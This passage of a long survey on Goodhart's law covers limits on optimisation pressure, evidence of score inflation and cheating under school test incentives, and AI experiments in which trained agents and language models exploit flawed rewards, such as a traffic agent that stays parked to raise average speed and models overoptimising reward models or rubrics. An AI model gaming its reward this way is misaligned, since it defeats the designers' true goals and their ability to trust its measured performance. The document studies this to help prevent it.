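| Glucose (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 9.2 | 16.4 | 16.8 | 16.9 | – |

(For chatbots that give a single answer, a penalty on occupancy is the same as one on actions.)

Unlimited optimisation was much worse than the reference policy in every test. The χ² penalty improved on the reference policy each time, though only slightly for the pandemic and the chatbot. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, and finding it requires the true reward, which designers usually can't measure. But the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions did.

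### How much pressure is right

Marklund and colleagues, whose theorem about the information a safe objective needs appeared under the third view, also proved a more hopeful result, which they call *Goldilocks' law*. However little information about people's values a designer can provide, some proxy, optimised with some positive amount of pressure, gives a better result on average than the best policy an agent could choose with no information. This holds if the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how good they really are, because then there is something to gain by choosing between them.

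Marklund and colleagues penalised the agent's KL divergence from those uninformed policies. When the pressure is very small, the change in true utility is roughly

pressure × covariance of the proxy and the true utility

so a proxy with even a slight positive covariance will help at first. The theorem shows that a good proxy and a suitable pressure exist, but gives a designer no way to find them. It also doesn't apply to every proxy. Among students who divide ten hours differently, grades and knowledge have a negative covariance, so even the gentlest pressure on grades lowers knowledge.

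Neth considers the simpler rule of stopping optimisation when things start to get worse. In the world with happiness and beauty, an agent that starts at (3, 3) and maximises happiness raises true utility from 6 to about 6.6 before lowering it. Someone who could see true utility start to fall would stop the agent close to the best possible point, without knowing the angle between the proxy and the true utility.

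But the true utility is usually hidden. Suppose students shift one more hour to drill each term, which lowers their knowledge by 4 points a term. The school interviews 25 students each term, and their results have a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between two terms' averages then has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a fall of 4 could easily be chance. With 100 interviews the standard error is 1.4, and the school would probably notice the fall. Even then, it could act only after some students had spent a term learning less.

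In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can determine in advance where optimisation will turn harmful. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation, because going too far could mean an irreversible loss of control. Their argument supports caution, but the same ignorance makes it hard to say where the limit should be. Maier and colleagues also consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default under strong optimisation. Majka and El-Mhamdi obtained this form mathematically by assuming that the worst options have the largest errors, which weakens the support their result gives to that view.

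### What a limit costs

A limited agent may miss the best options along with the worst. If ordinary students spend between one and three hours on drill, a quantilizer will never recommend spending all ten hours on understanding, because nobody studies that way. Kwa and colleagues similarly found that, for language models, a fixed limit on KL also limits how much true utility can improve if true utility is light-tailed. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an AI system's capabilities limits its potential value, and consider reducing the risk without this loss an important open problem. The loss is greatest where people want the agent to discover something new, such as a cure for a disease, because a good solution may look nothing like ordinary behaviour.

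Limiting drill has a further drawback when schools compete. A school that allows only two hours of drill gets an average grade of 56, while a rival that allows ten gets 80. If parents compare schools by their grades, the first school will lose students, even though its students know four times as much.

Voluntary limits may then achieve very little. Suppose 100 schools each limit drill, with the limits spread evenly between zero and ten hours. Students do all the drill their school allows, and parents choose the 10 schools with the highest grades. Students at those schools will have an average knowledge of 12, the same as when a quantilizer chose from every possible division of ten hours. The parents' choices applied the pressure that most of the schools had tried to avoid, even though no school maximised grades on purpose. To prevent this, a limit would have to apply to every school, or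 parents would have to stop choosing schools by their grades.

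## Do measures keep their meaning when they carry rewards? Evidence from schools

In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that achievement tests can be valuable indicators of what pupils know, as long as teachers teach normally and aim at general competence. He argued that once the scores become the goal of teaching, they lose this value and distort the teaching. He saw this as one case of a wider pattern, now called *Campbell's law*: the more people use a number to make social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor.

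One of Campbell's examples was a scheme in Texarkana, in the southern United States, that paid private contractors to teach children who had fallen behind. Their pay depended on how much each child's test score rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions that would appear on the final test. After an outside evaluator uncovered this, they argued that the agreed goal had been higher scores on that test.

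Supporters of the second view can blame the test, since a careful designer would have kept the questions secret. Supporters of the third view expect something similar with any fixed test, because each one leaves out something that teachers can give up. According to Campbell's law, the scores stop measuring what they used to measure, and the teaching also gets worse, which is proxy failure in the terms used here.

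Researchers test the first claim by comparing pupils' gains on the rewarded test with their gains on an unrewarded test of the same subject. If pupils gain much more on the rewarded test, its scores are probably *inflated*. Proxy failure would also require pupils to know less than they would have known without the reward.

### State tests and the national test

The United States is a good place to make this comparison because most states test nearly all their pupils, while the federal government tests a sample. The federal test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), is hard to drill for because each pupil answers only some of the questions. Trained outsiders usually run the session, and no teacher's pay depends on the result.

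Kentucky promised its teachers money if their pupils did better on a new state test. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported that scores rose in every subject area in elementary, middle and high schools. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information*, a 1998 RAND study by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined whether pupils had learned more. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but did not rise on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Mathematics scores rose on both tests, but the gains were roughly four times as large on the state test.

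Reviewers of Kentucky's state test said they would be uncomfortable using it to reward and sanction schools unless the state improved it, according to Education Week (1998). But Kentucky pupils' NAEP reading scores also rose between 1994 and 1998. Critics suspected that this was because more pupils with disabilities had been left out. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) describes how a researcher estimated the missing pupils' results from the state scores of similar pupils, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported and statistically significant. So inflated scores and real learning can occur in the same state, though nobody has shown that the rewards caused the learning.

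In Texas, the better-known case, pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the scores affected how the state judged teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth graders' reading scores in 1994 and 1998. On the state test, scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for others, close to the national trend. For comparison, small classes in Tennessee raised third graders' reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

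The two tests also showed different trends in the gap between white and black pupils. On the state test, the gap narrowed substantially, and by 1998 it was about half as wide as on NAEP, where it had grown slightly. Some of the difference may have arisen because the state test was too easy for the strongest pupils to show how much more they knew. But officials who relied on the state test alone would have believed that the gap was closing when it may not have been.

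Klein and colleagues didn't know what caused these differences, but thought narrow test preparation was one plausible explanation, because Texas published its questions after each test and the next year's version looked much the same. They also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 schools. Among individual pupils, state scores correlated reasonably well with scores on the other tests (0.42 to 0.53). Among school averages, there was little or no correlation (−0.07 to 0.21), although the other tests correlated strongly with one another (0.71 to 0.88).

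The study-hours example suggests one possible reason. Pupils in the same school get similar amounts of drill, so a pupil who scores higher than a schoolmate usually knows more. If schools differ widely in how much they drill, a school's high average may reflect more drill rather than more knowledge. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from 20 schools that did not represent the state.

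Another team at RAND, where Klein worked, had published a much more favourable report on Texas a few months earlier. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* described the two reports as seemingly contradictory, but the teams had asked different questions. The first team compared states after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds and found that Texas did well on NAEP. Klein and colleagues asked whether the state test exaggerated the improvement. They accepted that Texan fourth graders had gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations in mathematics on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, substantially more than fourth graders nationally. The Texan figures are therefore strong evidence that gains on the state test were inflated, but they are not evidence of proxy failure.

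### How much inflation is typical?

Kentucky and Texas attracted researchers because their gains were so large. For a more representative figure, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared two-year changes in state test and NAEP scores across the country between 2009 and 2024, leaving out states that changed their test in the meantime. On average, state test scores rose by 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. An earlier study of 26 states found a difference of 0.08 between 2003 and 2005. In Texas, the difference in reading was between about 0.09 and 0.17 every two years.

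If a difference of 0.05 continued for ten years, it would add up to 0.25, as much as the effect of small classes in Tennessee. It may not continue, because teachers probably find the easiest ways to raise scores in the first few years of a new test. Some of the difference may also be legitimate, since a state test can cover more of what the state asks its schools to teach.

State tests and NAEP showed similar patterns of improvement across states. After correcting for noise, reardon and colleagues estimated a correlation between 0.74 and 0.83. NAEP's small samples make its two-year changes imprecise, and a corrected state result was sometimes a better guide to the true NAEP change than the observed NAEP result.

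This is some of the best evidence for the second view. The state tests carried stakes for schools throughout the period and still contained a good deal of information. However, the correction required NAEP and might not work if states raised the stakes much further.

### A randomised trial in Kenya

Comparisons between American tests can't isolate the effect of the rewards, because states change many things at once. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied a trial in which a Dutch charity picked 50 of 100 rural Kenyan primary schools at random and offered their teachers prizes for two years. The prizes, such as a suit or a tea set, were worth between 21 and 43 per cent of a typical month's salary. They went to all eligible teachers in the schools with the best or most improved results on the district exams, and 24 of the 50 schools won prizes.

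The charity tried to close the obvious loopholes. Only pupils already enrolled when the programme began counted towards the average, so schools couldn't raise it by recruiting strong ones. A pupil who missed the exam received a very low mark, so schools had nothing to gain by encouraging weak pupils to stay at home. The charity also set separate exams that didn't affect the prizes.

| Difference from comparison schools (standard deviations) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year after the prizes ended |
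|---|---|---|---|
| Prize formula | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| District exams (rewarded) | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Charity's exams (unrewarded) | 0.05 | −0.02 | – |

By the second year, teachers had learned how the prizes worked, and the formula rose by 0.22. About two thirds of this came from the rule about absent pupils. A pupil who missed every exam received an average of about 13 points, while those who sat them averaged 38. Each extra pupil who turned up was therefore worth about 25 points to the formula, or two standard deviations. Attendance at the exams rose by 7 percentage points, which adds

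0.07 × 2.06 = 0.144

to the formula. Higher marks among the 59 per cent who sat the exams add only

0.59 × 0.136 = 0.080

The rule had removed one way to game the measure but created another. The dropout rate didn't change, so the extra candidates were pupils already in school who would otherwise have skipped the exam.

The higher marks seem to have come largely from exam technique. The district exams were almost entirely multiple choice, and so were the charity's exams in the first year, when the prizes had the same small effect on both. In the second year the charity mostly asked pupils to fill in blanks, and the effect on its exams disappeared. Head teachers reported more exam preparation sessions, but teachers were absent as often as before, about a fifth of the time. In a survey, 75 per cent of teachers said they had set more homework because of the programme, but pupils' reports showed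 no difference.

Glewwe and colleagues' results are less conclusive than this pattern suggests. The difference between the effects on the two exams was not statistically significant, and the estimate for the unrewarded exam is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.14 to a gain of 0.11. The trial therefore doesn't show that the prizes harmed learning, although most of the gain the charity paid for did not carry over to the unrewarded exam.

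### Cheating and the pass mark

Some gains on rewarded tests involve no teaching. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers or administrators in Chicago who had changed pupils' answers or leaked questions. They used the test answers of pupils in grades three to seven from 1993 to 2000, covering more than 40,000 classes.

They combined two signs of cheating. One was a run of answers that pupils were unlikely to have given independently, such as a whole block of identical answers to hard questions in a weak class. The other was a large gain that vanished when the pupils moved on to another teacher. They scored this by ranking each class's gain between 0 and 1:

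score = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class whose gain ranks at 0.95 this year and 0.1 the next scores 1.71 out of 2. If a gifted teacher had produced the same gain and the class ranked at 0.6 the next year, it would score only 1.06. In honest classes the two signs are almost unrelated, so Jacob and Levitt estimated cheating by counting how many more classes showed both signs than would be expected by chance. Depending on the cut-off, they estimated that between 3.4 and 5.6 per cent of classes cheated on at least one test each year.

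The true rate is probably higher, because the method missed more than 40 per cent of cases when they tested it by correcting six consecutive answers for half of a class on real answer sheets. It wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of simulated good teachers who produced the same gains honestly.

Chicago then let Jacob and Levitt check their suspicions. In spring 2002 the city retested more than 100 classes under controlled conditions (also described in Jacob and Levitt, 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*). Scores fell sharply in the classes where they suspected cheating, while the other classes kept their gains.

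Cheating also responded to incentives. In 1996 Chicago attached more importance to the tests, especially for low-achieving pupils, and cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in others. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of research on score inflation, instead blames lax security for inflated scores, whatever the stakes. Security clearly matters, since staff in Chicago handled the answer sheets after the test to erase stray marks. But it doesn't explain why cheating rose mainly where the stakes had risen. And because most classes showed no sign of cheating, drill could still inflate many scores even if security improved.

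A pass mark creates a less obvious distortion. If a state judges schools by the share of pupils who score at least 50, helping a pupil move from 48 to 51 raises that share, but helping another move from 15 to 40 does not. In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach compared Chicago pupils before and after the 1996 reforms, and before and after a federal law under which schools were judged by their pass rates from 2002. Both times, reading and mathematics scores rose among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. The pass marks varied by grade and year, and the pattern of gains suggested that teachers shifted their attention towards pupils near the current mark.

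This could happen even if the test were an excellent measure of each pupil's knowledge and no pupil learned anything useless. The fault lies in how the authorities turned the scores into a target. A designer can correct it by rewarding the average gain of all pupils.

### When unrewarded subjects improve too

A trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh did reward average gains, and its results were very different from those of the Kenyan trial. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman, 2011) compared 100 rural primary schools where each teacher's bonus depended on their own pupils, 100 where it depended on the whole school, and 100 with no bonus. The bonuses averaged around 3 per cent of a year's salary and grew with every extra point of improvement, so teachers had no pass mark to aim at.

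After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They improved both on questions that looked like those in the textbook and on questions that required them to apply an idea in an unfamiliar way. They were also ahead by between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations in science and social studies, which earned no bonus.

In a follow-up, Muralidharan found that the gains grew. Pupils who spent all five years of primary school under the individual bonuses were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.35 in language, and by 0.52 in science and 0.30 in social studies. The bonuses for whole schools, which resemble the Kenyan prizes, had smaller effects that were no longer significant after five years.

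As in Kenya, teachers were absent as often as before. They reported setting more homework and holding extra classes and practice tests, some of which would count as drill. This apparently helped pupils in other subjects too. In the multitask model described under the second view, rewarding one task encourages another if doing the first makes the second easier. A child who has learned to read can also read a science textbook, and most children in these schools still had a lot of basic reading to learn.

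The Indian and Kenyan results conflict less than they seem to. In Kenya the unrewarded exam covered the same subjects as the rewarded one in a different format, so it could reveal coaching in multiple-choice technique. In India the unrewarded exams covered different subjects, so they could reveal whether teachers had neglected those subjects. Indian pupils might therefore have gained in science and still have had somewhat inflated marks in mathematics. Their gains on unfamiliar questions make large inflation unlikely, but those questions were part of the rewarded tests.

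### Scores now and results later

Comparing two tests can't show whether either measures something that matters later in life. Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff addressed this in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (2014), using school and tax records for more than a million American children. They rated teachers by *value added*, how far pupils' test scores rise above what their earlier scores and backgrounds predict. Pupils who spent a single year with a teacher one standard deviation higher in value added were more likely to go to college and earned about 1.3 per cent more at age 28.

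The economist Jesse Rothstein reproduced these results with data from North Carolina but disputed the interpretation. He found that teachers with higher ratings tended to arrive when better-prepared pupils did, and that the estimated effects on later life depended too much on the choice of statistical controls to support strong conclusions.

Chetty and colleagues measured the value of teacher ratings that carried little reward at the time. Teachers had no strong reason to raise scores by drill, so a high rating usually meant good teaching. They warned that this could change if schools used the ratings to decide pay and dismissals. If their findings are right, test scores can be a good measure, as Campbell said of normal teaching, but the study can't show whether they remain one when teachers are rewarded for raising them.

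Scores can also mislead when no bonus depends on them. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), Scott Carrell and James West studied more than 10,000 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Everyone in a compulsory course takes the same exams, and students then take compulsory advanced courses that also have common exams. Carrell and West could therefore measure how each professor affected students' results in both the initial and later courses.

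In introductory calculus, the professors whose students did best in the course tended to have students who did worse in later mathematics and related courses. Less experienced and less qualified professors produced higher marks in the course but worse results later than their more experienced colleagues. Students gave better evaluations to the professors who raised their current marks, so a university that promoted professors on marks or evaluations might have promoted the wrong ones. The effects were small. A professor one standard deviation better at raising current marks raised them by about 0.05 standard deviations. One explanation is that inexperienced professors stuck closely to what the exam would cover, while experienced ones taught the subject more broadly.

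With AI tutors, current marks can stop reflecting learning much more quickly. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with their notes and textbook alone, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version that followed teachers' instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. All the students then sat an exam without help.

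| Practised with | Score in practice | Score in the unaided exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

(Both rows compare students with those who used only notes and a textbook.)

The ordinary chatbot produced something close to proxy failure. Students often asked it for the answer, which raised their practice scores but left them knowing less than if they had worked alone. They believed they had learned as much as the others. The tutor that gave hints avoided this harm, but its students got far higher practice scores without doing measurably better in the exam. A school that chose by practice scores would have preferred either version to a textbook.

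Nobody paid the students for their practice scores. The scores stopped reflecting learning because the software gave students a new way to get problems right, just as drill gave the student with ten hours a new way to raise her grade. The trial used a 2023 model in a few sessions of one subject, so it provides little evidence about the effects of better tutors used for a whole year.

### When people adopt the measure as their goal

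The Texarkana contractors may have been making excuses, but people sometimes sincerely come to believe that the measure is what matters. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler called this *surrogation* in 2012. For example, a manager who has to improve customer satisfaction may begin to treat the survey score as if it were satisfaction.

In one set of experiments, people who had been paid according to a measure of a strategy kept choosing whatever raised the measure after the pay stopped, even when doing so cost them money. People who only wanted the bonus would have stopped. Later experiments found that surrogation, which means treating a measure as if it were the strategy it represents, can occur when people only see a measure, with no pay attached.

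This is a problem for every view that relies on somebody remembering what the measure is for. Removing a reward for grades might not restore the old way of teaching if the staff now think of high grades as good education. The fourth view also assumes that a head teacher who asks for higher grades secretly wants knowledge, but he may have come to want the grades instead.

Surrogation is weaker when pay depends on several measures of the same strategy, which supports the second view's advice to combine measures. Choi and colleagues also found less surrogation among managers who had helped choose the strategy, but discussing it without a say in the choice made little difference.

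### What separates the two groups of studies

The size of the reward doesn't explain the results well. The Kenyan prizes and the Indian bonuses were both modest, and the stakes on American state tests varied without producing the same score inflation everywhere. Within one city, though, raising the stakes increased cheating.

How easily pupils can be drilled for a test seems to matter more. Score inflation was large in Texas, where each year's questions resembled the previous year's. Exam technique helped in Kenya, where the multiple-choice format was familiar and preparation classes were already common. The Indian tests included questions that were hard to prepare for without understanding the ideas being tested. The pupils' starting level may matter too. When children can barely read, almost any extra teaching helps with everything, but once these easy gains run out, a teacher under pressure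 may turn to drill.

The scoring methods also differed. A pass mark directed attention to a few pupils, and the Kenyan rule about absences rewarded attendance at the exam more than better answers. The Indian bonuses rewarded improvement across the whole class. These explanations are hard to separate because the studies differed in country, pupils and second test.

A larger trial could distinguish between these views. It would need three groups of schools with similar pupils. One group would receive no bonus, another a bonus based on a test with a familiar format, and the third the same bonus for a test whose format changed each year without warning. Outsiders would run every test, and all pupils would also take an unrewarded test of the same subject. If the second view is right, the group with the changing format should gain nearly as much on the unrewarded test as on the rewarded one. If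 teachers in that group still found ways to raise only the rewarded score, the third view would look much stronger.

The Kenyan trial was too small to do this. In its main comparison, the effects on the two exams differed by about 0.15 standard deviations, with a standard error of up to about 0.1. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a gap, researchers would need a standard error of about 0.054, which means roughly 160 schools in each group instead of 50. They would also have to run the bonuses for several years, since the Kenyan teachers needed a year to learn how the prizes worked. They would then have to follow the pupils into later courses and jobs to find out whether either test had measured anything that lasted.

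## Does stronger optimisation of a measure lower the true result? Experiments with trained systems

The school studies could not establish whether rewards left pupils knowing less, because nobody can observe knowledge directly. Researchers who train AI systems can avoid this problem by choosing the true objective themselves, training a system to maximise a flawed substitute, and tracking both.

Experiments with trained systems bear on a disagreement between the second and third views. Supporters of the third view expect true utility to fall eventually as an agent gets better at maximising an incomplete proxy, so more capable agents should do more harm. Supporters of the second view expect the result to depend on the proxy and on what the agent can do. Supporters of the fifth view mainly need to know when the fall begins and whether anyone could predict it.

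### Nine flawed rewards in simulated worlds

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran an early systematic test. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, the blood glucose of a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They sorted the flaws into three types and illustrated them with traffic examples. The last column counts the proxies for which the true reward fell as agents became more capable.

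| Type of flaw | What is wrong | Traffic example | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right features have the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for acceleration, which raises emissions | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological | A different quantity stands in for the same idea | Average speed in place of average journey time | 3 of 4 |
| Scope | The proxy covers only some places or times | Speed on highways only, which pushes congestion onto local streets | 1 of 1 |

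Pan and colleagues made the agents more capable by making the agents' neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward, but the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases it fell suddenly, at a point where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a busy highway. The true objective was to keep the average journey time short, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to keep the car stopped on the slip road. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all eleven then travel at 26 metres a second, the average speed is 26. If it stays stopped and the others continue at 30, the average is 300/11, or about 27.3.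 Stopping therefore earns a higher reward, even though the waiting car never completes its journey.

Capability can also grow in other ways. When the traffic agent could control its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In Riverraid, longer training raised both rewards at first and then lowered the true one. The Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth flying, had caused no such fall when only the size of the network changed. A proxy that still works when one kind of capability increases may therefore fail when another does.

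Another Riverraid proxy worked well throughout. It rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, whereas the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less, but they flew so much better that they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.)

Whether the glucose result is a failure depends on whose utility counts as true. Pan and colleagues used the patient's medical risk as the proxy, and the cost of treatment to a patient with little money as the true reward. Larger networks reduced the risk by giving more insulin. At the prices used, 32 cents for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit for every 4,200 units or so. It prevented too few visits to do so, and they recorded a failure, though a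 richer patient might have called it a success.

Most of the nine proxies correlated strongly with the true reward, even where maximising them did harm. The correlation was lower in the behaviour of fully trained agents than in that of agents early in training, but still high. As with the 80:20 students, a strong correlation was poor evidence that a proxy would make a good target.

The sudden changes also make failures hard to predict from smaller agents. Pan and colleagues tried to detect these failures by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent they trusted. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. All three detectors scored below 60 per cent on at least one of the five tasks.

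Pan and colleagues chose the nine proxies themselves, so the five failures are weak evidence of how often an ordinary designer's proxy would fail. The experiment does show that greater capability can make a harmless proxy harmful, though it doesn't always.

### A model in place of human judges

The same question arises with language models, but what people want from an answer is hard to write down. Developers therefore rely on a *reward model*, the program that learns to predict people's choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Checking the results against real people is expensive.

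In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of those labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the answers with the gold model.

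The gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, which measures how far optimisation has changed the model's behaviour. The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β sets how quickly that improvement turns into a decline. Each method has its own values of α and β. The original model's average gold score is set to zero.

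For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and returns to zero when d = α/β. The table uses invented coefficients, with α = 1.

| Answers to choose from | KL | Gold score if β = 0.25 | Gold score if β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

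With β at 0.25, the best number of answers to generate is about 150. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it to about 24 million answers, far more than anyone would generate. Both curves rise and then fall, but only a developer using the less robust proxy, with β at 0.25, would see the fall.

In the reinforcement-learning formula, the score peaks when log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that value of d. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimise.

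Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their peaks were higher and came later. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons gave no improvement over one pass, but training on four times as many different comparisons gave much better results.

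The size of the language model had surprisingly little effect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher score. But both models' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is some evidence against the idea that more capable systems always exploit a proxy more, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

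The formula also implies that revising the measure should help, as supporters of the second view recommend. Suppose developers divide reinforcement learning into k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by

β × d × log k

Gao and colleagues derived this from the fitted curve and did not test it.

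The main limitation is that the gold model is itself a stand-in for people's judgements. One sample question in the study by Gao and colleagues was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, the proxy picked the correct one, "A sponge". From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. From 30,000, it picked an account of how water gets into potholes, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that any error in the gold model is additional.

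### Combining several reward models

If a single reward model has errors that optimisation can exploit, several models might expose each other's mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this by training groups of five. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

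combined score = average − λ × variance

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose all five models give one answer a score of 2. They give another answer scores of 9, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The second answer has the higher average, 2.6, but its lowest score is only 1. With λ = 0.5, the penalty brings it down to about −2.5. Both cautious rules choose the first answer, and the average chooses the second.

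Coste and colleagues used open models in a similar setup, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. In some tests they reversed a quarter of the preference labels, because people often disagree about which answer is better. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, the gold score fell with the average but never with either cautious rule, even when labels were reversed.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced the fall in the true result, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, preventing the fall took a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered performance considerably. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall with other models, and obtained much of the benefit with less computation by using one network with three scoring outputs.

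This is good evidence for the pessimism described under the second view. But the five models started from the same pretrained network, learned from the same data, and differed only in random details of training. Like the five examiners who all trusted fluent writing, they may share a mistake, such as scoring long answers too highly, and no way of combining their scores would correct it.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the fall in measured quality and may have made it worse.

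These results come from older systems. Pan and colleagues trained small networks for single tasks, and the language models in the later experiments had at most about 7 billion parameters. Current systems are much more capable, and developers now train them with different kinds of reward.

### More data and better judges

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model setup on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how much improvement a given number of human comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve, and the gain over the original model is at most

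σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this limit.

More data raises the limit very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 37 per cent. In the experiments, the peak gold score did grow roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from an existing model rather than training a new one, and they had no human judges.

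Many developers now use a language model as the judge. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that choosing the most accurate judge can go wrong. Their gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, learned to predict which of two stories had more votes on Reddit. They trained smaller judges to imitate it and used these to train story-writing models. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before each verdict, while others gave only the verdict.

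The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that gave only a verdict produced writers with a higher peak gold Elo rating. In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means the gold judge would prefer the version rated 803 about 85 per cent of the time.

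Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. A smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive. Using a larger judge generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. A developer who chose a judge only by its accuracy on existing stories would repeat the school's mistake of trusting its records of the 80:20 students.

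### Training on written rubrics

For questions in medicine or science, developers increasingly write a *rubric*, a list of things a good answer should do, and have a language model check the answer against each item. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways this can fail. The language model may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

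To study the checker, the researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters using either a weak checker or a strong one. They compared the checker's verdicts with those of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). At regular intervals, they measured the share of rubric items newly credited to the trained model that all three judges rejected.

| Checker used in training | Subject | Newly credited items that all three judges rejected |
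|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

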